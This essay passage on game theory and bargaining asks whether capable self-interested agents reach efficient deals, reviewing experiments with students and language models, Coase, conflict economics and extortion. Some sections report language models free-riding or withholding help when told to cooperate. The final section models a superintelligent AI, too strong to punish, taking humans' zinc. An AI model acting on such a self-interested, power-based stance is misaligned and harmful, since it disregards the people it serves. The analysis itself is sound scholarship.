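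However, these students did not know how intelligent their partners were. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that revealing players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because smarter players had less trust in less able partners. In a battle of the sexes game where the two outcomes were not very unequal, smarter players tried to force the one they preferred. So some of the good results in the mixed sessions may have depended on players not knowing their partners' intelligence. If far more capable agents could easily tell who was less capable, they might not treat them as well as Proto's higher scorers treated their partners.

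Earlier studies support the main result, but less strongly. *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5–8% more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. But universities with high scores also differ in many other ways, such as how rich their students are, and Jones could not assign students to universities as Proto and colleagues assigned them to sessions. Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel found some of the same behaviour in pairs of players. A pair's average intelligence score helped predict whether both would cooperate, and high scorers were more likely to return a partner's cooperation in the second round.

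In games played only once, the evidence is mixed. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner’s dilemma game* links intelligence to less cooperation when nobody can retaliate. But Proto and colleagues cite a trust game in which people with higher intelligence scores handed over more money at the start, though a purely self-interested player would expect nothing back. People bring some concern for fairness into the laboratory, so even a very cooperative group of students does not clearly show what self-interest alone can achieve.

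### Language models as players

Researchers can control how much a language model reasons before it answers, which is difficult to do with people. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used a *public goods game*. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among the four. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, while o1, an OpenAI model built to reason at length before answering, contributed in 20. In a prisoner's dilemma, the figures were 95 and 16. GPT-4o also contributed less often when Li and Shirado made it reason in steps, and with 15 steps it contributed 33% of the time.

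Some models did not fit the pattern. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in at least 93 of 100 trials in each game, with or without extended reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, cooperated in 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas.

o1 usually keeps its points, which is the correct choice for a self-interested player in a single game. If it contributes 100 points, the pot grows by 200, but it gets back only 50. Its low cooperation score may therefore show only that it worked out which choice would earn it the most points. Li and Shirado suggest that models like GPT-4o are generous because their training rewards behaviour people approve of.

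Li and Shirado also had groups of four models play ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o models averaged 3,932 points, and groups of o1 models averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding. GPT-4o contributed less often as the rounds went on, while o1 contributed more often, and in evenly mixed groups the overall rate of cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%. But the researchers did not tell the models that the game would repeat until new rounds arrived, and never told them how likely another round was. Players who cannot estimate δ have little basis for cooperating now for the sake of later rounds, so this was a poor test of foresight.

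In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a similar game. Each copy could contribute up to 20 tokens a round and choose to join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

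More reasoning did not always mean smaller contributions, though. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting, 11.1 at the medium setting and 12.6 at the high one, though the high figure comes from a single run. Its earnings fell from 43.7 tokens a round to 41.5 and then 37.0. If all the players had contributed nothing, each would have earned 40, more than they did at the high setting. Punishment probably explains much of the fall in earnings, because each token spent on it destroys three of another player's. A high rate of cooperation is therefore weak evidence that the players are better off.

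Ability seems to play a different role in games about using up a shared resource. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe an earlier simulation, GovSim, in which smaller models kept exhausting the resource despite good intentions. Those models seem to have failed more from a lack of competence than from a lack of generosity.

It is also hard to tell what a language model is trying to achieve in these games. It has nothing to spend its points on, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their models no goal. The problem is clearer in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), where models lost nothing by helping another agent, yet some withheld help even when told to cooperate, and more capable models sometimes helped less. In their written reasoning, the models often treated the task as a contest. A self-interested agent would not care whether another agent did well unless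 it affected its own results, so self-interest alone does not explain why these models withheld help. Tiny rewards for helping changed their behaviour.

Instructions also strongly affect whether models cooperate. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found that models tended to cooperate when their prompts covered several rounds and made clear that one player's gain need not be another's loss. One of the games simulates firms choosing how much to produce. When such firms cooperate, they produce less and charge more, which leaves their customers worse off.

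### What the rules of the game contribute

More recent models may differ less from each other. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in four social dilemmas. All six always defected when a game was played only once, regardless of their size or whether they used reasoning. The study then tried four rule changes, which let players meet the same partner repeatedly, see a new partner's past behaviour, hand their decision to a mediator, or sign contracts that moved payoffs between them.

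A contract can solve a prisoner's dilemma. In one version, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 2. The defector now gets 1 instead of 3, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of 0. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

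A mediator works more like one of Tennenholtz's programs. It announces in advance that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is therefore no worse than defecting if the other player defects, and each player gets 2 if both delegate.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four changes let rational, self-interested players reach any outcome of the original game that is better for all of them than its equilibrium. In practice, contracts and mediators worked best, and repetition worked much less well when partners kept changing. In a simulated population where models that earned more became more common, cooperation rose under these changes, whereas optimisation tends to produce defection in one-off dilemmas. Even when the models cooperated, they usually gave their own payoffs as at least part of the reason.

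Of the language-model experiments described here, this one best supports the bargaining argument, because its result does not depend on the players being kind. It also shows how much the argument depends on rules enforced from outside. The experimenters enforced every contract and made sure the mediator did what it had announced. Nobody could seize another player's points, hide what they had done, or refuse to let a weaker player take part. Smarter agents might build institutions that do the same jobs, but these games start with those institutions in place, so they do not test whether self-interested agents would create them.

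The players also had very little to negotiate, because in most of these games the experimenter had already decided what each choice would pay. But Ruth and Ben would first have to agree how many pairs of shoes 50 hats are worth, and each might turn down a good offer in the hope of a better one.

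## Why capable bargainers can still fail to agree

Ruth wants to sell an old sewing machine, and Ben might buy it. Each knows what the machine is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. If it is worth $400 to Ruth and $600 to Ben, any price in between would leave both better off. But Ben wants Ruth to think he won't pay more than $450, and Ruth wants Ben to think she won't accept less than $550. If both stick to their bluffs, there is no sale, and together they lose $200 in gains from trade.

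Even people who bargain perfectly can fail to reach a deal, and private information is only one of the reasons.

### Private information

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether any bargaining rules could meet four demands at once:

- Each side does best by reporting its true value, if it expects the other to do the same.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
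- No outsider puts in money.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

Capable bargainers can fail to agree when each knows only their own value for the good. The seller may hold out for a higher price, or the buyer for a lower one, and they can miss a trade that would have benefited both. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that when participation is voluntary and there is no outside subsidy, no bargaining rules can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does. This holds if the two values are independent and each could lie anywhere in a range that overlaps with the other's.

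The argument also covers bargainers who bluff, even though honesty is one of the four demands. Suppose Ruth and Ben each told a trusted computer their true value, and the computer then bluffed for them exactly as they would have done themselves. Ben couldn't gain by lying to the computer, because he would already have chosen the bluff that served him best. Every way of haggling therefore has an honest version with the same results, so if no honest rules can meet the other three demands, no way of haggling can either.

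Suppose each value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. If Ruth and Ben traded whenever Ben's value was higher, together they would gain $167 on average. This average includes the half of cases in which there is nothing to gain.

They cannot get all of it because keeping both of them honest takes more money than their trades create. Ben can always bargain as if the machine were worth $10 less to him than it is. He then does as well as a buyer who really values it at the lower amount, plus an extra $10 each time he gets the machine. Honesty has to leave him at least as well off. If every worthwhile trade took place, a Ben who values the machine at $600 would get it 60% of the time, and adding up these small advantages from $0 to $600 gives him an expected gain of at least $180. Averaged over all his possible values, the figure is $167. The same reasoning gives Ruth $167. Together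 they would have to receive $333 on average from trades that create $167, so an outsider would have to supply the rest.

Without a subsidy, the best possible rules let Ruth and Ben trade only if Ben's value exceeds Ruth's by at least $250, a quarter of the range. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) puts the resulting gains at 9/64 of the range, out of a possible 1/6. Here that is $141 out of $167, or about 84%. Ruth and Ben miss the 44% of worthwhile trades that offer the least gain.

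A simple game can achieve this. Ruth and Ben each write down a price, and if Ben's is higher, they trade at the average. Myerson and Satterthwaite report that in equilibrium Ruth writes two-thirds of her value plus $250, and Ben writes two-thirds of his plus $83. If Ruth values the machine at $400 and Ben values it at $600, she writes $517 and he writes $483, so they don't trade. If Ben instead values it at $700, he writes $550 and they trade at $533.

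Reading people better might help, but better strategy would not, because the theorem already assumes that both sides calculate perfectly. If Ruth could tell that Ben's value was at least $600, and he could tell that hers was at most $400, the ranges would no longer overlap and they could always trade at $500. But Ben has just as much reason to get better at hiding his value. And if better guesses only narrow both values to the same $100 range, Ruth and Ben still lose 16% of the possible gains, though those gains are smaller.

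*Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proved that the best trading rules always secure at least half of the possible gains, however the buyer's and seller's values are distributed, as long as those values are independent. In some cases, the share secured is arbitrarily close to half. Mathematicians previously knew only that the worst case lay between 32% and 74%. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) extends the result to markets in which many buyers and sellers have to find partners.

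Even very simple rules can do well. If someone sets a price of $500 and asks Ruth and Ben to accept or refuse, neither has a reason to lie, and they get 75% of the possible gains. Kang and Vondrák note that the losses from fixed prices vanish as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Private information therefore matters most where two parties have nobody else to deal with, such as neighbouring states or a factory and its only supplier.

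However, self-interested bargainers may not want the best rules. If Ruth can name one price and refuse to haggle, she does best by asking for the midpoint between her own value and $1,000. Her average gain rises from $70 under the best rules to $83, but Ben's falls from $70 to $42, so the total drops from $141 to $125. Ruth must be able to commit to her price, because she will be tempted to lower it after Ben refuses. In this case, a greater ability to commit helps Ruth but reduces the total gain.

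### Deals that shift power

Other deals fail even though everyone knows what everything is worth, because nobody can credibly promise to stick to the terms. This problem is especially serious in politics. According to the political version of the Coase theorem, as stated in *The Political Coase Theorem*, people should agree on efficient policies when there are no transaction costs, however bargaining power is distributed. Yet many rulers have kept their countries poor, which is hard to explain if they could have sold their consent to reform.

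Suppose a king takes 60 of the 100 that his country produces each year. Independent courts would raise output to 150, because merchants would feel safe investing, but the courts would also stop the king from taking whatever he wants. The merchants could offer him 80 a year for life. He would gain 20, and they would have 70 left instead of 40. But once he has given up his power, the merchants can stop paying. If he instead keeps enough soldiers to collect his 80, he probably has enough to collect 120, so the merchants won't invest. Greater intelligence would help the king and the merchants see this problem sooner, but it wouldn't solve it.

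The threat of retaliation, which kept Ruth and Ben honest when they traded every year, does not help much here. It works only while the victim can still punish the cheat, and the king loses that ability by giving up his power. He could give it up in small steps and stop if a payment failed to arrive. But after the final step he has nothing left to threaten with, and both sides may foresee this and never begin, by the same reasoning that made the ten-year trade in hats and shoes fail.

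In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the example of two countries that might fight over territory. Suppose they agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60% of the territory. But the territory would make it stronger, and it could use that strength to demand the rest.

Some evidence suggests that commitment is what is missing in such cases. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment in which groups reached better outcomes when their members had more ways to commit. This held even when only some players could commit, and when players had to redistribute political power to use the opportunity. As in the language-model games, though, the experimenters supplied the ability to commit.

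### Staying away from the negotiation

The Coase theorem assumes that everyone affected is already taking part in the bargaining. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argued that if deals are voluntary, people must also be free to stay out of the bargaining. They therefore studied a two-stage game in which people first decide separately whether to take part, and those who do then bargain without costs or friction.

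Three households could share a well that costs $100 to dig and is worth $60 to each of them. If all three attend a meeting, they dig the well, pay about $33 each, and gain about $27 each. If one household stays home, the other two will still dig the well, because it is worth $120 to them together. They gain $10 each, and the absent household gains $60 because it pays nothing. So a household that expects the other two to attend gains more by staying away.

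Two households might attend and dig the well while the third stays at home, but each would prefer to be the one that stays at home. All three might also stay at home, since a household that turns up alone will not spend $100 on something worth $60 to it. If they have no way to settle who goes, and each decides at random, the only equilibrium in which anyone attends is for each to go with a probability of three-eighths. They then dig the well only 32% of the time, although it costs $100 and is worth $180 to the three of them together.

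In Dixit and Olson's model, outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium.

Defenders of the Coase theorem can reply that the example is unfair, because nobody has the right to keep the absent household away from the well. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, answer this with a case where the owners can keep people out. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. The good cable gives them the largest joint gain, 16, or 8 each.

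Now suppose family A refuses to contribute. Family B can buy a cable alone and sell access to A later, and they will split the value of that access equally. With the good cable, B ends up with 24 − 32 + 12 = 4. With the poor one, it gets 20 − 25 + 10 = 5, so it buys the poor one. Family A gets 10, more than the 8 it would get by sharing the cost from the start.

| | B takes part | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
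| A takes part | 8 each | A 5, B 10 |
| A refuses | A 10, B 5 | 0 each |

Each family loses out by taking part if the other will take part, so they never settle on the good cable. They still gain 15 of a possible 16 if exactly one refuses, but nothing if both refuse in the hope that the other will give in. Foresight makes things worse here, because a family that did not realise it could buy access later would simply have paid its share.

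A family able to refuse every offer should arguably also be able to make one, for example by demanding a larger share of the gains from the good cable. Ellingsen and Paltseva admit that their assumption here is debatable. Their later paper, *Confining the Coase Theorem*, finds that two parties who are free to make contracts reach an efficient outcome in every equilibrium that passes its consistency test, even if either may refuse to negotiate. With more than two parties, voluntary participation can make every such equilibrium inefficient. This matters for the bargaining argument because most of the externalities that people worry about affect more than two parties.

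Hong and Lim (2016) ran Dixit and Olson's game as an experiment. Groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicted, particularly when there were more players. As with the students in repeated games, a sense of fairness may partly explain why they did better than predicted.

### Promises that change the game

Contracts can also fail because of what people promise in them. In the language-model experiments, a contract that made a lone cheater compensate the victim solved the prisoner's dilemma, but it took effect only if both players signed. Suppose instead that Ruth and Ben can each make binding promises without the other's agreement before they post their parcels. The payoffs are still 3 each if both send good wares, 1 each if both send rags, and, if only one cheats, 5 for the cheater and 0 for the other.

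Ben promises to pay Ruth 2.5 if he sends rags and she sends good shoes. If Ruth made him the same promise, neither would gain by cheating, and they would get 3 each. But Ruth can do better by promising instead to pay Ben 1.1 if he sends good hats and she sends rags.

Ben now does better by sending good hats, whatever Ruth does. If she sends good shoes, he gets 3 by sending good hats and 2.5 by sending rags. If she sends rags, he gets 1.1 by sending good hats and 1 by sending rags. So Ruth sends rags, pays him 1.1 and keeps 3.9. Together they get 5 instead of the 6 they could have had.

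Ben cannot protect himself by choosing a different promise. Whatever he offers to pay Ruth, she can promise to hand it back and add her 1.1, which guarantees her 3.9. He can do the same to her. They never have more than 6 to share, so any pair of promises leaves at least one of them with 3 or less, and that person would have done better with a different promise. So no pair of promises is stable, even though both traders can bind themselves to their promises and know each other's payoffs. Two slower traders might have made the obvious promises and got 3 each.

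Requiring both signatures solves this problem. Ruth may still be the tougher bargainer and insist on a contract in which both send good wares and Ben pays her 1.9. That would leave him with 1.1, as before, but she would have 4.9, so she would no longer gain by wasting the good shoes. Joint contracts can stop people from destroying value to get a larger share, but they do not make the shares fair.

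### What cheaper bargaining would solve

Optimists can reply that all this describes bargaining with today's tools, which is a strong reply for some obstacles and a weak one for others. If finding partners, talking and drafting contracts cost nothing, the tenant above the café would get her quiet night, because the only thing in her way was the cost of arranging a deal worth $70. Ruth might still fail to sell her sewing machine, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem already assumes that bargaining is free. The households would still hope that someone else would go to the meeting. The king's case depends on whether transaction costs include the cost of enforcement. If they do, his are so high that no deal is worth making, and a cheap way to enforce promises would help him.

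The two kinds of obstacle can also overlap. A party can create transaction costs on purpose, as family A did by making itself impossible to negotiate with. This can happen even when there are few parties and nothing stops them from communicating. Barry, Hatfield and Kominers observe in *Coasean Keep-away* that people often think transaction costs are low in such cases.

Software agents that negotiate for people could greatly reduce the time and effort that bargaining usually takes. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two people's AI assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation. One assistant gives way in return for payment from the other, and later spends the money on something its user cares about more. Hardly anyone would bother to arrange this in person. Tomašev and colleagues think well-designed markets of this kind could bring unprecedented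 coordination.

Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of harm a year to each of 1,000 homes. The factory has the right to smoke but would stop for $50,000, or $50 a home. If each household also had to pay a lawyer $80 to join the deal, joining would cost more than the harm from the smoke. If agents did the work for ten cents a household, each household could gain almost $50. But a household that stays out gains the full $100 as long as the others still pay, so an agent loyal to its owner should advise staying out. If enough households did so, the deal could fail even though joining it was worthwhile for everyone.

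If bargaining costs less, agents may also do more of it. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and they expect pressure towards ever faster negotiation, much like high-frequency trading in shares. They suggest that the extra computing power could be seen as effort spent on building consensus. That may be right when the agents are looking for new deals. But when they are only arguing over the price of a sewing machine, whatever one side wins by outspending the other is the other's loss, and what both spend on computing reduces their combined gains from the trade. Tomašev and colleagues also worry that fast negotiation could widen inequality, and that a crash among the agents could spread to the rest of the economy.

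Better verification could deal with private information more directly. Assadi suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a claim is true without revealing anything else, and reliable lie detectors, if anyone invents them. Suppose Ben could easily prove what the sewing machine is worth to him. If it is worth only $300, he would want to prove it, because otherwise Ruth might hold out for more. But then Ruth would suspect that a buyer who offers no proof values the machine highly. This gives a $600 buyer a reason to prove his value too, and then an $800 buyer, until only the buyers who value it most have nothing to gain from proof. So private information could disappear even if nobody values openness in itself.

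This would not necessarily be good for Ben. If Ruth can name a final price and also knows what the machine is worth to him, she will ask for just under that amount. They will make every worthwhile trade, but his average gain will fall from $42 to almost nothing. Keeping that value secret prevented some deals, but it also protected him. Proof also requires evidence, and Ben can show a bank balance or a rival offer more easily than how much he wants something. Assadi notes that technology might instead make deception more effective.

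To address the commitment problem, Hovi and collaborators propose, as Assadi describes, that countries signing an environmental treaty deposit large sums, which they would lose by breaking it. Deposits would also work for Ruth and Ben. Each gains 2 by cheating an honest partner, so a deposit of more than 2 would keep them honest. The king's merchants gain 80 a year by breaking their promise, so they would need to deposit a much larger sum, with someone whom neither they nor the king could rob.

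Assadi also discusses "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement. The rivals would need to trust the machine, and a programming contest in 2015 showed how hard that could be. Contestants wrote software for nuclear disarmament inspections, and the code had to look correct but be capable of giving false results. The winning program would accept an object containing very little fissile material as a genuine warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

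Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid these problems by showing each other their code and modifying themselves so that they cannot break a promise. Assadi doubts this because, if such systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be no more transparent to them than our brains are to us. He does expect future actors to put a lot of resources into becoming trustworthy, since people already go to great lengths to protect their reputations. But he thinks it is too early to be confident that they will become transparent enough to trust each other, and the treaty-bot example is a good reason to agree.

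None of these tools gets the third household to attend the meeting about the well. Dixit and Olson's own remedy is a form of coercion. The village could, for instance, tax all three households to pay for the well. On a much larger scale, Assadi lists a world government as one way to stop competition from pushing the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. But self-interested agents would first have to set up such a body, and each would prefer to leave that to the others. Once it existed, whoever controlled it could spend the taxes on themselves.

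## When force or threats pay better than trade

The economist Hirshleifer, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, wrote that people can make a living by producing goods and exchanging them, or by taking what others have produced. Producing adds to total wealth, while taking only transfers it and uses some up in the struggle. A self-interested agent will divide its effort between the two according to how much it gains from each. Taking includes nonviolent acts, such as sabotaging a competing firm or suing for money that someone else earned.

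Hirshleifer complained that economists had studied how people produce things but largely ignored how they take them from others. He summed up the Coase theorem as the claim that people never pass up a deal that benefits both sides. He paired it with what he called Machiavelli's theorem, that nobody ever passes up a chance to gain at another's expense. Premise 1 of the bargaining argument is safe to assume only where agents gain more from deals than from taking, which depends on who would win a fight and how much the winner would lose in it.

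### How much effort goes into taking

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, set out a simple model of the choice. Suppose Ruth and Ben each have 100 days of work a year and live where there are no courts or police. A day's farming yields a sack of grain, and a day at the forge yields a weapon. After the harvest they fight, and the winner takes all the grain. Ruth's chance of winning is her share of the weapons, so if she makes x weapons and Ben makes y, the number of sacks she can expect is

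x/(x+y) × (200 − x − y).

If neither made weapons, they could have 100 sacks each. But then Ruth could spend one day making weapons and win all 199 sacks, so Ben has to arm as well. The only equilibrium is for each to make 50 weapons. If Ben makes 50, Ruth expects 50 sacks by matching him, 48.9 by making 40 weapons, and 49.1 by making 60. They waste half their effort, whether they fight or divide the grain in proportion to their weapons.

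How much they waste depends on how decisive weapons are. If each side's chances of winning depended on the square root of its stock of weapons, a lead would matter less, and each side would spend only a third of its time making weapons.

The outcome also depends on who is better at farming. Suppose Ruth can grow four sacks a day and Ben still grows one. She now gives up four sacks for each day at the forge, while he gives up one, so he makes 83 weapons to her 42 and wins two-thirds of the time. On average, he ends up with 167 sacks and she ends up with 83, though he could have grown only 100 himself and she could have grown 400. Like the weaker producer in Ricardo's example, Ben does well by specialising in whatever he gives up least to make, which here is weapons.

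Suppose Ruth and Ben farm equally well, but each of her weapons is as effective as a hundred of his. She needs only 9 weapons to win 91% of the time. Even so, she expects 91 sacks, fewer than the 100 she could grow if nobody stole, because Ben spends 91 days at the forge and grows hardly anything. She would do much better if he farmed all year and then gave in without a fight.

Trade can make these struggles worse. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) describes a country where two groups compete for land that produces oil. Suppose the land yields 100 barrels, and each of 100 workers either makes a tub of butter or carries a gun. Half the land is secure, and the groups divide the rest in proportion to their guns. If people spend equal amounts on oil and butter and there is no foreign trade, a barrel costs 0.8 tubs of butter and 20 workers carry guns.

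Suppose foreigners will pay 1.33 tubs a barrel. The contested land becomes more valuable, so 33 workers carry guns. The country gains from trade but loses more from the extra arming, and its welfare falls by about 3%. It is better off than without trade only if the foreign price is above 2.2 tubs. If oil were cheaper abroad than at home, the country would gain both from trade and from having less to fight over.

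There is some evidence that valuable resources attract violence. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite a study of Colombia, where oil prices rose 137% between 1998 and 2005 and paramilitary attacks increased an additional 14% in the average oil-producing municipality. They also point out that the world spent about 2.3% of its output on armed forces in 2023, while estimates of the cost of trade restrictions range from 0.01% to 0.2% of output.

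### What the stronger side can demand

Since fighting is wasteful, both sides should prefer to agree on terms. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions, there are settlements both sides would prefer to war. Suppose states A and B both claim a territory, and A would win a war with probability p. Fighting would impose losses of a on A and b on B, measured as fractions of the territory's value. A therefore expects p − a from fighting, and B expects 1 − p − b. Both prefer peace if A's share is anywhere between p − a and p + b.

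| A's chance of winning | Cost to A | Cost to B | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 45–55% | 45–55% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 85–95% | 5–15% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 98–100% | 0–2% |
| 100% | 0 | 5% | 100% | 0 |

When A has a 90% chance of winning, B can still count on 5%, because it could expect that much from fighting. Once p + b reaches 1, B can count on nothing. The most it can hope for is 1 − p + a, which also shrinks to zero as A's victory becomes certain and its losses from fighting fall to zero. Of the losses in a war, only A's protect B, so a weak state may have reason to mine its bridges or prepare to burn its oil wells.

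An agent far more capable than its neighbours would probably be more likely to win a war against them and would lose less in winning. As bargaining theory predicts, its neighbours could accept its terms instead of fighting. The settlement would be a Pareto improvement on war for everyone who might have fought, but it could leave the neighbours with nothing.

Fearon thinks only two things can stop rational states from finding such a settlement: private information they have reason to misrepresent, and promises they cannot commit to keep. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things nobody can divide are commitment problems too. For example, two states could draw lots for a holy city, but the loser might fight for it anyway.

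When rivals can't commit to agreements, those who care more about the future may be more willing to fight because, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out, a war can change the balance of power for years. Suppose two equally strong clans share a harvest of 100 sacks a year. Each spends 25 sacks' worth of effort on weapons to protect its half, which leaves it with 25. If they fight, half of this year's harvest burns, but the winner takes the rest, keeps every later harvest and no longer needs weapons. After subtracting the effort spent on weapons, each clan can expect an average of nothing this year and 50 sacks in every later year, compared with 25 a year under peace.

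The clans prefer war whenever δ, again the weight they give to next year's payoff, is above 0.5. At 0.9, war is worth 450 to each clan and armed peace 250. The same patience kept Ruth and Ben honest in their yearly trade of shoes for hats. Disarming and sharing the harvest would be worth even more than war, 500 to each clan, but neither can be sure that the other has given up its weapons.

### Compromise in proportion to power

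Fearon's bargaining range also applies to groups that disagree about values. In *Gains from trade through compromise*, Brian Tomasik imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists competing for control of the future. If each side has an even chance of winning everything, and winning is worth 100, fighting is worth 50 to each. They might instead agree to remove the wild animals that the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals do not need. He suggests this could be worth 60 to each.

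But if the ecologists had a 90% chance of winning, they would turn that deal down, since fighting would be worth 90 to them. The welfarists would have to accept any deal worth more than 10. The amount of suffering at stake would improve their position only if it won them allies or made them fight harder. Tomasik concludes that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power", which he regrets but sees no way around. He adds that a small movement likely to grow should be wary of settling early, because it may get better terms later.

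Some agents may not want to compromise. Tomasik gives the example of an agent that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. To this agent, half of the available matter is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so it would rather take a 50% chance of getting everything. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

In Piccione and Rubinstein's model of an economy governed by strength, people also reach an efficient outcome without compromise. Suppose ten people want ten houses. The strongest takes the house she likes best, the next strongest takes his favourite of those left, and so on until the weakest gets the last one. No swap would please both sides, because anyone who preferred a weaker person's house would have taken it already. The weakest may hate his house, but the result is still Pareto efficient for the ten of them.

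### How threats differ from trade

Suppose Ruth threatens to burn down Ben's $10,000 workshop unless he pays her $6,000. Ben does better by paying than by refusing, but unlike a willing trader, he would be better off if they had never met.

Ben might doubt that she would burn the workshop, because if he refuses to pay, burning it gains her nothing and costs her perhaps $500 in effort and risk. So she has to commit herself, for example by paying an arsonist who will go ahead unless he hears that Ben has paid.

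Threats can also target what people care about. In Forethought's essay, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources for projects he thinks worthless. This would not work if Bob were purely self-interested. If the negotiations fail, the animals suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

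Threats may do much more harm if people carry them out. Suppose groups with different values bargain over the future, spend 99% of its resources on good things, and spend 1% on carrying out threats. If each unit of resources spent on threats does as much harm as a unit spent on good things does good, the future has 98% of the value it could have had. If it does 50 times as much, the future has 49%, and if it does 99 times as much, the future has none. On some moral views, there is a limit to how much good the world can contain but not to how much bad, so beyond a certain point no amount of extra wealth could make up for the harm.

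MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even a small risk of threats being carried out could cancel much of the value they expect from bargaining. They do not estimate how often this would happen, and they say they have not studied the question closely. Little public research exists, partly because people worry that writing about threats will encourage them.

### Defences against threats

Ben's obvious defence is to refuse to pay. If Ruth knew that he would never pay, threatening him would only cost her $500. But if he refuses with probability q, she expects to gain $6,000 × (1−q) − $500 × q, so the threat is profitable unless he refuses more than 92% of the time. He also needs to convince her that he will refuse before she hires the arsonist. However clever they both are, if he commits to refusing and she commits to carrying out the threat, each without knowing that the other has committed, the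 workshop burns.

Ben also needs to know which demands count as threats. The café band is bargaining normally when it holds out for what the bar would pay, but it is making a threat when it demands a fee to stop playing on the pavement. One test is whether someone would still do the harmful thing if nobody could pay them to stop. Coase's cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd just so that the farmer would pay him to shrink it. This test would count that as a threat, but he could easily claim that he just wanted more cattle. If Ben is too quick to refuse demands that look like threats, he will lose good deals.

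Another proposal is to adopt a *surrogate goal*, a new goal that diverts threats away from what someone really cares about. Bob would change his motivations so that he would pay as much to stop Alice from printing a certain meaningless number as to stop her from mistreating animals. If printing the number costs her no more, she may as well threaten to do that. Then if negotiations fail, she prints the number instead of mistreating animals.

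Bob's surrogate goal does not stop Alice from extorting money. She also has to believe that he cares about the number, or she will go back to threatening animals. If he would pay less to protect the surrogate than to protect animals, the animals remain the better target, and if he would pay more, he gives people a new reason to threaten him. People cannot easily change what they want in this way, so the idea seems better suited to software that bargains on someone's behalf, or to agents that can rewrite their own goals.

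Laws against threats would protect Ben even if he weren't stubborn. But MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that all groups would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that such a system would be stable. The group that gained most from making threats would lose the most under it, and if that group were also the strongest, the others could not force it to accept the system.

### Why the strong may hold back

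The strong can also lose by taking too much. The economist Mancur Olson used this point in 1993 to explain why some rulers leave their subjects better off than others do. A roving bandit takes everything he finds, since anything he leaves will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit, who controls one area for a long time, can do better by taxing it.

Suppose a bandit settles among peasants and taxes their grain. They would grow 100 sacks if they could keep it all, and one sack fewer for each percentage point of tax. If he takes everything, they grow nothing. He gets the most by taxing them at 50%, when they grow 50 sacks and he takes 25. He may also pay to keep other bandits away. The peasants are much better off than under roving bandits, but they keep only a quarter of what they would have if nobody robbed them.

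Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies this reasoning to an AI far more capable than people. The AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. As long as people can punish theft, and would rather go to the trouble of punishing it than put up with it, the AI will buy the zinc. Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong for anyone to punish, and considers what else might restrain it.

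An AI may take less now if it benefits from what people produce later. Suppose it can either take all 100 tonnes of this year's zinc and get only 10 tonnes a year afterwards, because people stop trying to produce more, or take 60 tonnes every year. It prefers 60 tonnes a year if its discount factor δ is above (100−60)/(100−10), or about 0.44. Thompson expects the AI to be patient, because it could be backed up and would have no natural lifespan.

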